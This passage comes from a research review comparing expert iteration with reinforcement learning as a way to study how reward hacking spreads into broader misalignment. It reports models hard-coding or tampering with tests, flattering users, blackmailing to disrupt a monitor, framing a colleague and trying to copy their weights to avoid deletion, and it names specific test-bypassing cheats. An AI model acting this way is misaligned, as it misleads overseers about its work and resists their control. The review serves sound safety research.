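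Gaming rose by an average of 2.6 times, but the increase varied widely between tasks, with a rise of 19 percentage points on code selection and only 1 point on the email task. Gaming is also easiest to defend on code selection, because the prompt says that the tests alone will decide the score. A model that picks the hard-coded program may be following its instructions more literally. That defense doesn't apply to the email task, where gaming means hiding an accusation from the user, and training had almost no effect there.

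### Imitating another model's cheats

In a second experiment, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used cheats from a different model. They prompted a version of GPT-4 to seek approval, kept its high-reward answers, and either fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on them or put 20 of them in its prompt. They tested each method with and without a scratchpad. Gaming on held-out datasets was 1.3 to 2.0 times as high as in the better of two baselines.

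It's tempting to conclude that a model generalizes more from cheats it finds itself, since 2.6 is larger than 2.0. But the experiments differ in too many ways:

- The 2.6 compares the model with itself before expert iteration. The other figures use the stricter of two comparisons, with the untrained model and with a model trained on helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Expert iteration used only prompts that reward gaming. About half of the synthetic examples came from prompts where the honest answer earned the reward.
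- Fine-tuning used at most about 600 synthetic examples, a tenth of what expert iteration used.
- All the expert-iteration runs used a scratchpad, but only half of the synthetic settings did.
- The synthetic experiments also tested the model on each training dataset in turn, after training it on the other three. Those datasets resemble one another more than they resemble the four test datasets.

The choice of baseline could matter a lot, because training on harmless answers also increased gaming in most settings. The researchers suggest that almost any fine-tuning may weaken a model's safeguards, and that practice may help the model understand this kind of question. Expert iteration could have had both effects too, so some of the 2.6-fold rise may not come from rewarding cheats. The experiment did not include a run with the filter reversed, which would show how much.

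### Controls for the effect of selection

A smaller experiment in the same study does isolate the effect of filtering, over a single round. The researchers sampled answers to the opinion questions from GPT-3.5 Turbo, then fine-tuned one copy of it on 500 sycophantic answers and a control copy on 500 unfiltered ones. The copy trained on sycophantic answers gamed more than both the control and the original model on every dataset except code selection and the email task.

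Expert iteration on all four training datasets had its largest effect on code selection, which did not change in the sycophancy experiment. The wider range of training tasks might explain the difference, but so might the scratchpad or the extra rounds.

Later work on self-training without a reward also suggests that selection matters. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then repeatedly fine-tuned models on their predecessors' unfiltered outputs. The trait usually stayed level or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat replies, it grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. Most of these runs restarted from the original model in each cycle, so they are a less closely matched control for expert iteration that continues from the latest model.

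Training a model on its own outputs can be harmful. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained models to reproduce the predictions they would have made with a short cue added to the prompt. The 20 training prompts were harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely. With the cue "Excellent", Qwen3 14B's compliance with harmful requests on a separate benchmark rose from 31 to 97 percent, although the training did not reward compliance. The 97 percent figure comes from the training stage with the highest scores, and self-distillation differs from fine-tuning on plain samples. Still, the result shows that bad behaviour can increase after self-training without a filter, so an expert-iteration experiment needs an unfiltered control to rule out self-training alone as the cause.

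The sycophancy experiment had one, so it gives the cleaner evidence that selection alone can spread gaming to new tasks. It used no negative samples, so a model can become less honest on other tasks without being penalized for honesty. Penalties might still add to the effect, but the study had no reinforcement-learning run to compare with.

### The reasoning that the filter keeps

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues attribute the spread of gaming to training on the scratchpad. The filter selects samples by their final answers alone, but fine-tuning also trains the model on the reasoning that led to those answers. Reasoning that raises the score on all four training tasks, such as working out what the grader will reward, is reinforced most often, and the model then applies it to new tasks. According to GPT-4 Turbo's labels of scratchpads from before and after training, the trained model more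 often considered the other person's beliefs and how its answer would be evaluated.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward answers. The same logic applies to reasoning. If 30 percent of all scratchpads mention the grader but 50 percent of the winning ones do, fine-tuning on the winners to convergence raises the share to 50 percent. The mathematics of small steps implies that reinforcement learning would favour the same reasoning at first.

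Other results from the study suggest that explicit reasoning doesn't fully explain why gaming spreads to new tasks. Models fine-tuned on synthetic cheats without a scratchpad still gamed held-out tasks 25 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those with one, and on two datasets the models without a scratchpad gamed more. In some cases, training on the short sycophantic answers also spread gaming more than training on scratchpads full of reasoning about how to cheat. The researchers suggest that a model with safety training may learn a cheat more easily when it doesn't have to state it explicitly.

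The best evidence that reasoning matters comes from an experiment that filtered out cheating programs. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) adapted the code-selection problems so that GPT-4o-mini had to write the program itself. A system prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases for the faulty one, which it did 28 percent of the time. They sampled ten answers per problem, kept only the honest programs, and fine-tuned the model on these with the encouraging prompt removed. Its gaming rate on new problems of the same type rose above its original level, nearly matching that of a model trained in the ordinary way only on cheating programs.

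Although the programs were honest, GPT-4o-mini mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning traces that came with them, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32 percent, and noticed that one was wrong in 20 percent. Other OpenAI models trained on the same data also gamed more than copies trained without the change of prompt, so the effect probably does not depend entirely on hidden patterns that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up from its own text, though it was strongest in that model.

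Gaming fell when Azarbal and colleagues left the prompt unchanged between sampling and training, as expected when a model trains on its own honest answers, so filtering did not cause the increase. Removing the prompt made the samples off-policy, as reflection had in the curriculum replication. The team recommends sampling with the prompt and training without it as a way to build model organisms. This would also solve the shortage of cheats that stopped the curriculum runs, but a model trained this way is poor evidence of what ordinary reinforcement learning would produce, because the prompt has supplied reasoning that the model might never have sampled.

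### Selection by a simulated audience

The experiments described so far used tasks where the reward directly favours a known cheat. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, instead rewarded persuasion and looked for dishonesty as a side effect. Two models wrote sales pitches, election statements and social-media posts, with instructions to stay truthful. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model, in a single pass, on the version the majority chose and the reasoning behind it. The table shows the percentage of outputs GPT-4o judged harmful on new items, before and after this training.

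| Behaviour | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 → 1.4 | 2.3 → 2.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in election statements | 26.7 → 30.0 | 23.0 → 24.5 |
| Disinformation in election statements | 5.7 → 7.0 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Disinformation in social-media posts | 1.7 → 4.0 | 7.8 → 6.6 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 → 1.7 | 1.0 → 1.2 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most of the changes are small. El and Zou report the first change as a 57 percent increase in misrepresentation. If the model wrote one pitch per product, that is about 15 misleading pitches instead of 9, a difference that could easily be chance. The trained Qwen model also sold no better than the original, so there was hardly any gain in sales for dishonesty to explain. Only the rise in social-media disinformation for Qwen is clearly too large for chance on its own. One round of choosing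 the better of two answers is weak selection, and the paper has no reinforcement-learning run to show what stronger optimization would do.

### Adding failures to the training data

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues left PPO to future work. They thought it plausible that gaming would spread at a different rate under other training methods, because methods differ in how much they discourage poor answers and how well they learn from rare successes.

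Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came closer to a comparison in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful answers. They began with expert iteration, then switched to an iterated version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also works in rounds but trains on badly rated answers as well as highly rated ones.

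With KTO, the model learned within a few iterations to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval, and to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues write that expert iteration gave similar results but seemed to converge more slowly and less reliably. They argue that the training method should matter little because the flawed feedback is the root cause. The comparison supports this only loosely, since it comes from preliminary runs for which they give no numbers. It also covers cheating on the training tasks, not gaming on held-out tasks.

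Such cheating may not always spread. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the KTO models often scored about the same as before training. In another experiment, only 2 percent of simulated users rewarded harmful advice, and the model learned to give it mainly to them while treating the others properly. Training on prompts where the cheat fails may teach a model when to cheat, which would limit the spread. The 15-round experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo had no such prompts, so its 2.6-fold rise may overstate what a more realistic mixture of prompts would produce under either method.

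Roe and colleagues found one setting in which a trait reliably grew. They used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In each cycle, they marked the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, then continued training from the latest model. Traits such as superstitious optimism kept growing, in some runs to an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. Negative samples were therefore not enough on their own, and carrying the weights forward seems to have mattered too. Expert-iteration papers should say whether each cycle restarts from the original model or continues from the latest one, because restarting, which helped on mathematics problems, might hold back the spread of gaming.

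*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on a number puzzle in which they could override the program that checks their answers. The fine-tuning used filtered synthetic data. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, gaming rose after each stage. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 4 percent at the start to 41 percent at the end. The models cheated differently on HumanEval, by hard-coding the answers to visible tests.

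The second rise could come from reinforcement learning itself or from more training on a task that rewards cheating. To separate the two, researchers could copy the model after the fine-tuning stage, give one copy more rounds of filtered fine-tuning and the other reinforcement learning, and compare them on HumanEval once both game the puzzle equally often.

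## Direct comparisons of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Training copies of one model by each method and testing them on the same held-out tasks is the most direct way to find out whether fine-tuning spreads misbehaviour as reinforcement learning does. In the better-controlled comparisons, which model generated the training samples, and how recently, mattered more than whether the update used negative samples. This is encouraging for expert iteration with frequent resampling, but less so for a single round of filtering and fine-tuning. It also makes training on another model's demonstrations a poor guide to reinforcement learning. However, most of this evidence concerns forgetting or emergent misalignment, and little of it concerns gaming on held-out tasks.

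### What a fair comparison has to match

A fair comparison uses the same starting model, prompts, reward, and number of samples, and trains both models to the same gaming rate and the same distance from the starting model.

The starting model matters because safety training can make some behaviours too rare to sample. A researcher who fine-tunes one model on demonstrations and runs reinforcement learning on a more heavily safety-trained one could mistake the effect of safety training for an effect of the algorithm.

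Training prompts affect where misbehaviour spreads. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on bad answers to 12 kinds of prompt, combining three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four types of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same type of request than to prompts on the same topic. A fine-tuning run and a reinforcement-learning run that start with the same prompts can also end up training on different ones, because a threshold filter drops every prompt on which the model didn't cheat, while reinforcement learning can return to those prompts later and teach the model to cheat on them.

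A fair comparison also requires GRPO and expert iteration to use the same reward, including any cut-off. If GRPO trains on a graded score while expert iteration keeps only the top-scoring answers, expert iteration may select a more extreme cheat. Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses no reward, so whoever writes them decides what the cheating looks like.

Matching the number of samples is difficult because the two methods train on different fractions of the answers drawn. Suppose a model games a task 10 percent of the time and a researcher draws 10,000 answers for each method. GRPO with groups of eight learns from about 5,700 of them, because the other groups contain no cheats, while expert iteration with a threshold filter learns from 1,000. If the researcher instead matches the number of answers used in training, expert iteration needs several times as many draws as GRPO. A difference between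 the methods is more convincing if it appears under both kinds of matching.

If fine-tuned and reinforcement-learning models game their training tasks at different rates, that difference can hide other effects of the training method. EleutherAI's reinforcement-learning runs rarely gamed their tasks, so comparing them with the models it later fine-tuned on exploits would mostly measure how much cheating each had learned. Researchers can avoid this by saving checkpoints throughout training and comparing those that game the training tasks equally often.

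Even then, the trained models may differ in their KL divergence from the starting model on the training prompts. In the earlier three-behaviour example, the model starts with probability 0.90 on honesty, 0.08 on cheat A and 0.02 on cheat B. The table shows four policies that all game the task every time.

| Trained policy | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|
| 80 percent A, 20 percent B | 2.30 |
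| Only A | 2.53 |
| Only B | 3.91 |
| Only a cheat that started at 1 in 10,000 | 9.21 |

The top row shows the policy that a filtered round would train toward with unlimited samples. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that no policy that always earns the reward is closer to the starting model than this one. Demonstrations can teach a cheat that the model would hardly ever have sampled, like the one in the bottom row.

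If one method naturally keeps the model closer to its starting point, comparing the methods at equal distance removes part of the difference that a researcher wants to measure. Plotting held-out gaming against both the gaming rate and the distance is better than relying on a single pair of final models.

### Fresh samples and forgetting

A model that loses its safety training while learning a narrow task is likely to behave worse elsewhere, so emergent misalignment may partly be a kind of forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. They then measured the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, including two safety benchmarks. They compared GRPO with three kinds of fine-tuning, each using only correct answers:

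- answers from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B
- the model's own answers from a single filtered round
- the model's own answers from repeated filtered rounds, with fresh samples for each pass of training.

The table gives results for fine-tuning on the larger model's answers and for two reinforcement-learning methods. Each cell shows the gain on the trained task, then the drop on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop means that performance on other tasks improved slightly.

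| Model and trained task | Larger model's answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
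| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Models often learned less with REINFORCE, which here amounts to expert iteration with constant resampling, than with GRPO, and this may partly explain why they forgot little. But on arithmetic, the Qwen model improved about as much with REINFORCE as it did from training on the larger model's answers, and only training on those answers caused a large drop on other tasks.

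Although a single filtered round used the model's own answers, it caused a significantly larger drop on other tasks than GRPO did for a similar gain. Repeated rounds, which Chen and colleagues tested on two Qwen models, matched or beat the accuracy of fine-tuning on the larger model's answers and caused little or no more forgetting than GRPO.

The starting model writes the answers used in a single filtered round, so training on another model's text can't explain the forgetting. A more likely cause is hard training on a fixed set of samples. A learning rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy, even with more passes over the data. A gaming experiment that uses one round at a default learning rate could teach less gaming than GRPO would but damage the model's safeguards more. These two errors would shift the measured misbehaviour in opposite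 directions.

Shenfeld and colleagues more cleanly separated the effect of fresh samples (the model's own current answers) from that of negative samples (incorrect answers). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions in four ways. GRPO and a version of REINFORCE that trained only on correct answers both used fresh samples. The other two methods used answers from outside sources, either correct ones alone or correct and incorrect ones together. With fresh samples, the model forgot little and stayed closer to its starting point than with outside answers. Adding negative samples made little difference with either source of answers.

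That is good evidence that expert iteration doesn't need negative samples to preserve a model's other abilities, as long as it resamples often enough. It is weaker evidence about gaming, where penalizing honest attempts could itself do harm.

How far training moves a model from its starting point seems to account for much of the pattern. In a small image-classification experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues could predict forgetting almost perfectly from the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, with either training method. The fit was looser for language models, where KL divergence explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. Chen and colleagues report that the relationship didn't always hold in their experiments, so matching models on KL divergence alone is probably not enough.

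Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the policy closest to the starting policy among those that always earn the reward. Their proof treats training as repeatedly reweighting the policy towards successes and refitting the model to the result, which is more like repeated filtered rounds than PPO's small steps. In the three-behaviour example, training with small gradient steps produces a policy that uses A almost exclusively, which is slightly further from the starting policy than the result of a well-sampled filtered round.

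### Who wrote the bad answers

Forgetting is only an indirect measure of misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested misalignment more directly in *Conditional misalignment*. They asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on either its own false answers or Qwen's. Both versions used the same 6,000 questions and the same system prompt, which asked for false answers to trivia and honesty on everything else. They then asked the fine-tuned models unrelated questions that tend to reveal emergent misalignment.

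With the training prompt still in place, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6 percent after training on Qwen's. With two differently worded prompts, the model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment. In a second pair of models, DeepSeek-V3.1 benefited substantially from training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not.

The version with the model's own answers is very close to one round of expert iteration. The filter removed refusals, correct answers and hints that the falsehood was deliberate. It also removed any answer containing a word that begins with "a". Dubiński and colleagues added this arbitrary rule because a model learns almost nothing from unfiltered samples of its own output.

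The comparison uses the same starting model, questions and number of examples, but doesn't control for how far training moves the model. Another model's answers are usually less probable under the starting model than its own, so training on them tends to move it further. In a follow-up with five sets of answers, misalignment was greater when the answers were less probable under the model being trained. "On-policy" and "off-policy" are therefore better thought of as the ends of a scale, with answers sampled under a special prompt or after several failed attempts in between.

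A model trained on its own samples can still become misaligned if the training signal comes from a misaligned source. Askin and colleagues had student models answer harmless prompts, then trained them using the probability a misaligned teacher assigned to each token they wrote. The students became misaligned even though they never trained on the teacher's text. The effect was about as strong as when students learned from the teacher's answers and full probabilities, and stronger than with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers.

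This result rules out the simple explanation that a model stays aligned as long as it trains on text it wrote itself. It can't be used to predict how much misalignment reinforcement learning would cause, because such a teacher gives feedback on every token, whereas a reward gives one number for a whole answer. A fair comparison has to match how the samples are judged as well as which model writes them.

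### Rewarding o3-mini for wrong answers

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on bad advice and insecure code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a "helpful-only" version of it, which had no safety training, on separate sets of 6,000 wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. Both versions became broadly misaligned, to a similar degree.

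For reinforcement learning, the team used o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, and a helpful-only version of it. A second model graded the answers and rewarded inaccurate ones, or accurate ones in control runs. The team trained the models on insecure code and on health, legal and car-maintenance advice. They then gave the models 44 unrelated prompts and counted the answers that showed intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

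Misalignment increased during training, and the helpful-only models showed substantially more of it than the safety-trained ones. Models rewarded for bad advice mentioned alternative characters in their reasoning far more often than models rewarded for good advice, and some called themselves "AntiGPT" or adopted a "bad boy" persona.

The team notes that demonstrations carry a lot of information about how a misaligned model talks, while a reward is a single number. Since o3-mini became misaligned when trained on a reward, the training probably brought out something already present in the model. If a reward can bring out a misaligned persona, repeated filtering may do so too, because in expert iteration with a threshold filter the grader only determines whether each answer is kept.

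Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behaviour may matter more in on-policy training than in off-policy training. This would explain why safety training made a difference for o3-mini but not for GPT-4o. Both versions of GPT-4o trained on the same kind of prepared text, while each version of o3-mini trained on its own answers.

The hypothesis is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. GPT-4o and o3-mini are different models, and only o3-mini reasons at length before answering, so the contrast could come from the model instead of the training method. The team also chose checkpoints by coherence, testing the latest one at which less than 5 percent of answers were incoherent (and less than 15 percent by a looser standard). The two versions of o3-mini could therefore have differed in how much they had learned or how much training had changed them.

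### What the hypothesis predicts for expert iteration

Expert iteration is on-policy at the start of each round, so if the hypothesis is right, safety training should reduce the spread of misbehaviour under expert iteration as it did under reinforcement learning. A single round should depend even more on the starting model than reinforcement learning does, because that model generates every sample.

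Safety training could have this effect in two ways. It could make bad answers rarer, so that fewer pass the filter, though a researcher can compensate by drawing more samples. It could also change the kind of bad answers the model gives. Suppose one in five of a helpful-only model's wrong answers is knowingly harmful and the rest are mistakes, while only one in fifty of a safety-trained model's wrong answers is knowingly harmful. A grader that selects only for wrong answers would keep both kinds, and a round of training to convergence on the filtered answers would reproduce those proportions. The two models would then give wrong answers equally often but would probably differ in how badly they behaved elsewhere.

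Researchers could test this by running one filtered round on each version of a model, then fine-tuning each version on the other's answers. If the swap reverses the gap between the versions, the hypothesis is probably right. If the gap persists, safety training must protect the model in some way that doesn't depend on sampling. The experiment needs only four fine-tuning runs.

The best supporting evidence so far comes from *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026). They used GRPO to train 11 chat models on ratings from simulated users, half of whom rewarded harmful validation or political flattery. In one setting, where the model acted as a therapist, larger chat models exploited these users less. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter base models, which had no chat or safety training. Both became about as exploitative as the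 smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation.

Base models also lack training in following instructions, so safety training may not be the whole explanation. The protection also didn't hold when the model was a general-purpose assistant that had to infer from a user's writing style whether they wanted validation. In that setting, larger chat models exploited users more. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that off-policy training bypasses the protection, but their main experiments all use GRPO, so they inferred this contrast without testing it directly.

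One of their runs shows how a short expert-iteration experiment could mislead. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model started with no measurable tendency to exploit the susceptible users more than the others, and this did not increase during the first half of its 300 GRPO steps. Exploitation then rose sharply and ended higher than in the two smaller Qwen models. Sampling from the starting model did not reliably predict this rise. A round of sampling and filtering at the start would have produced little exploitation to select, and a researcher could easily have concluded that the model was safe.

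Eshuijs and colleagues also argue that how a method selects samples affects how well the starting model protects against learning harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues drew one conversation for each of 160 prompts and trained on the ten best and ten worst. If 1 percent of conversations used a harmful strategy that always earned top ratings, those conversations would make up about 16 percent of the positive examples. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, which Eshuijs and colleagues say limits it to reinforcing behaviour the model produces consistently.

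This overstates the difference. The GRPO runs sampled about 3,000 answers, half of them to susceptible users, so a strategy used 1 percent of the time would appear about 15 times with those users. Whenever it clearly beat four similar answers in its group, GRPO would give it an advantage of about 2, strongly reinforcing it. Selecting from a large pool concentrates rare behaviour in the training set, so an expert-iteration experiment that ranks all its samples together may need less searching than one that picks the best answer to each prompt. But both GRPO and expert iteration can amplify a rare cheat once the model samples it.

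### When the training task is gaming itself

The grader in the o3-mini experiment was meant to reward bad advice, so giving it wasn't gaming in the usual sense. Wang and colleagues also studied a model from the o3-mini family that learned through reinforcement learning to tamper with the tests on programming tasks. Its grader didn't detect the changes, and by the end of training the model was cheating about 80 percent of the time. A control run on the same tasks with a stricter grader produced almost no cheating. Separately, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic examples of similar cheats.

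Both cheating models scored zero on the team's main test for misalignment, but they were more deceptive than their controls. They more often claimed to have answers that required tools they didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of a goal. GPT-4o also made up more facts about events after its training data ended, but o3-mini did not.

The similarity is mildly reassuring for researchers who use fine-tuning, but the two models were different and were trained to different levels of cheating. Equal scores of zero also show little about whether one method brings a model closer to misalignment than the other. Measuring a model's internal activity may help. The team had found an internal feature associated with toxic characters, and it became more active in the fine-tuned GPT-4o despite the score of zero. In separate experiments, the feature responded when only 5 percent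 of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared. Comparing the feature's activity in models trained by expert iteration and reinforcement learning could reveal differences that the usual questions miss.

*School of Reward Hacks* can't settle whether expert iteration can substitute for reinforcement learning, because GPT-4o wrote its training examples. Taylor, Chua and colleagues found that a model trained on these examples tried to cheat in 94 percent of chess games, and that after this training GPT-4.1 sometimes tried to copy its weights to avoid deletion. Training on the coding examples alone did not produce emergent misalignment. Taylor and colleagues list the absence of reinforcement learning as a limitation. This matters in practice because Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS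 120b became misaligned from fine-tuning but not from reinforcement learning.

The prompts in School of Reward Hacks could still support a fair test. A researcher could discard GPT-4o's answers, have the model being trained write its own, and score them by the metric named in each prompt. Expert iteration and GRPO could then use the same prompts and scoring. A third condition could train on GPT-4o's original answers to show how much it matters which model wrote the samples.

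## Misalignment experiments that used reinforcement learning

Several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models to cheat, and they differ on how much broader misalignment resulted. Anthropic found broad misalignment, an open reproduction found it on some tests but not others, and a third study found almost none, although its models cheated on many kinds of task. None of these studies reports a matched run of expert iteration, so they can't directly show what expert iteration would have missed. But related experiments show that broad misalignment can appear after very little reinforcement learning, and that the cheats a model uses can change a lot during a run.

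### Anthropic's production environments

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude models on coding environments from the company's real training runs. The environments had three known loopholes. A program could exit with a success code before the tests ran, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or alter the testing software to report every test as passed.

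Yudelson and Ivanov write that Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover such cheats unaided. MacDiarmid and colleagues therefore told the model about them in one of two ways. In the prompted setting, they described the cheats in the system prompt. In the other setting, before reinforcement learning began, they trained the model on synthetic documents (invented articles and blog posts) that mention the cheats.

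Models that learned to cheat also showed misalignment on unrelated tests. They pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. Yudelson and Ivanov describe the effect as strong and consistent across all the evaluations. MacDiarmid and colleagues could prevent it by stopping the cheating, by adding varied safety training, or by using an inoculation prompt, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case.

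### The open reproduction on Olmo and GPT-OSS

Outside researchers can't rerun that experiment, because Claude's weights and Anthropic's environments are private. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a reproduction with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

They trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The tasks were programming-contest problems with the same three loopholes, hard enough that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent. In the prompted setting, the system prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat for most strengths of the KL penalty. In the document setting, about 70,000 synthetic documents described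 the cheats and the prompt did not mention them. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in this setting, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Broad misalignment emerged much less reliably than gaming. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses on four tests, for runs without a KL penalty. In the monitor test, the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that detects misalignment. In the colleague test, the model worked as a trading assistant and could invent a legal violation by a human colleague to gain influence. The prompted rows come from the most misaligned runs, while the document rows cover every run that learned to cheat.

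| Model and setting | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompted | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1 | 18 |
| Olmo 32B, prompted | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompted | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 65 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 39 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9 | 25 |
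| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15 | 15 |

Most of the misalignment in the Olmo models appears on the colleague test. A model with a generally worse character should misbehave on most of the tests, but the Olmo models mostly misbehave on one or two. The two Olmo 7B runs in the document setting differ by 26 points on the colleague test, although only the random seed changed. A gap that large could easily arise by chance between one reinforcement-learning run and one expert-iteration run.

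Training on the synthetic documents made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their model. Golechha and colleagues also trained control models the same way but with the loopholes closed. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its control, but the Olmo 7B control became more misaligned during training, so cheating may explain only part of Olmo 7B's high misalignment scores.

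In a side experiment, Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B on examples of insecure code, and its average misalignment across the tests rose by about 4 percentage points. The same model averaged about 6 percent after reinforcement learning. Neither method made it very misaligned, which suggests that the choice of model limits misalignment as much as the choice of algorithm does. However, the model learned different behaviour from different sources of text in the two runs, so the similar numbers don't show that the methods are equivalent.

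Every run in the reproduction used both negative samples and fresh sampling, so their effects can't be separated. The reproduction does show that the samples need not be strictly fresh, since the training software let them lag one update behind the model. Training length is a less likely explanation, because Golechha and colleagues usually tested a checkpoint from just after gaming peaked, and whatever misalignment they found had already appeared by then.

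### Broad misalignment after 24 steps

A much shorter run produced stronger results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The prompt hinted that the model could cheat by exiting before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs. Training lasted 24 steps of four problems each. In runs where the model learned to cheat, the cheating rate reached almost 100 percent, and misalignment rose with it. Misalignment did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

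In a second set of runs, misalignment stayed flat from the point where gaming saturated until training ended, which is good evidence that the length of training was not the cause. Jose and Stastny explain that the advantages are close to zero by then, so the model stops changing. The misalignment came from the short period in which the model switched from honest attempts to cheating. An expert-iteration run with 24 small filtered rounds would refresh its samples as often as reinforcement learning did and be cheap enough for most research groups to try.

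Negative samples remain a possible cause. The tests were wrong, so honest solutions always failed, and the negative samples were mostly honest attempts or failed cheats, as in the reward-tampering curriculum. This could be tested in another 24 steps by dropping the negative samples from the GRPO update, as Zhu and colleagues did on mathematics problems, but Jose and Stastny report no such run.

Some reinforcement learning runs used an inoculation prompt, which told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that gaming them counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to game the tests, but it ended up about as misaligned as models that had never gamed them. These runs had fresh samples, negative samples and the same number of steps, so those three features together are not enough to cause broad misalignment. The context in which the model cheats must matter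 too. Expert iteration can use the same prompts, so a useful first check on it as a substitute would be to test whether inoculation has the same effect.

How a model learns about the cheats also changes the outcome. Jose and Stastny trained another copy of Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented gaming as a helpful way for developers to find vulnerabilities. This copy described gaming more favourably, even under hostile questioning, yet it became more misaligned after the same reinforcement learning. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their combined measure, while the five prompted runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had made no difference, the four document runs would take the top four places less than one time in a hundred. Part of the gap on the monitor test existed before reinforcement learning, but the overall difference persisted when they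 excluded that test. An expert-iteration study that describes the cheats in a prompt is therefore not comparable with a reinforcement-learning study that teaches them through documents, regardless of any effect of the update rule.

### Widespread gaming without broad misalignment

Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open reasoning models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a large mix of software tasks, without hints, synthetic documents or a KL penalty. Some tasks were existing benchmarks that a model could already cheat on or that the researchers had made easier to cheat on, and others were new environments built to reward many different cheats. A curriculum helped the models find their first cheats, and the researchers adjusted the mix as the models mastered some of the tasks.

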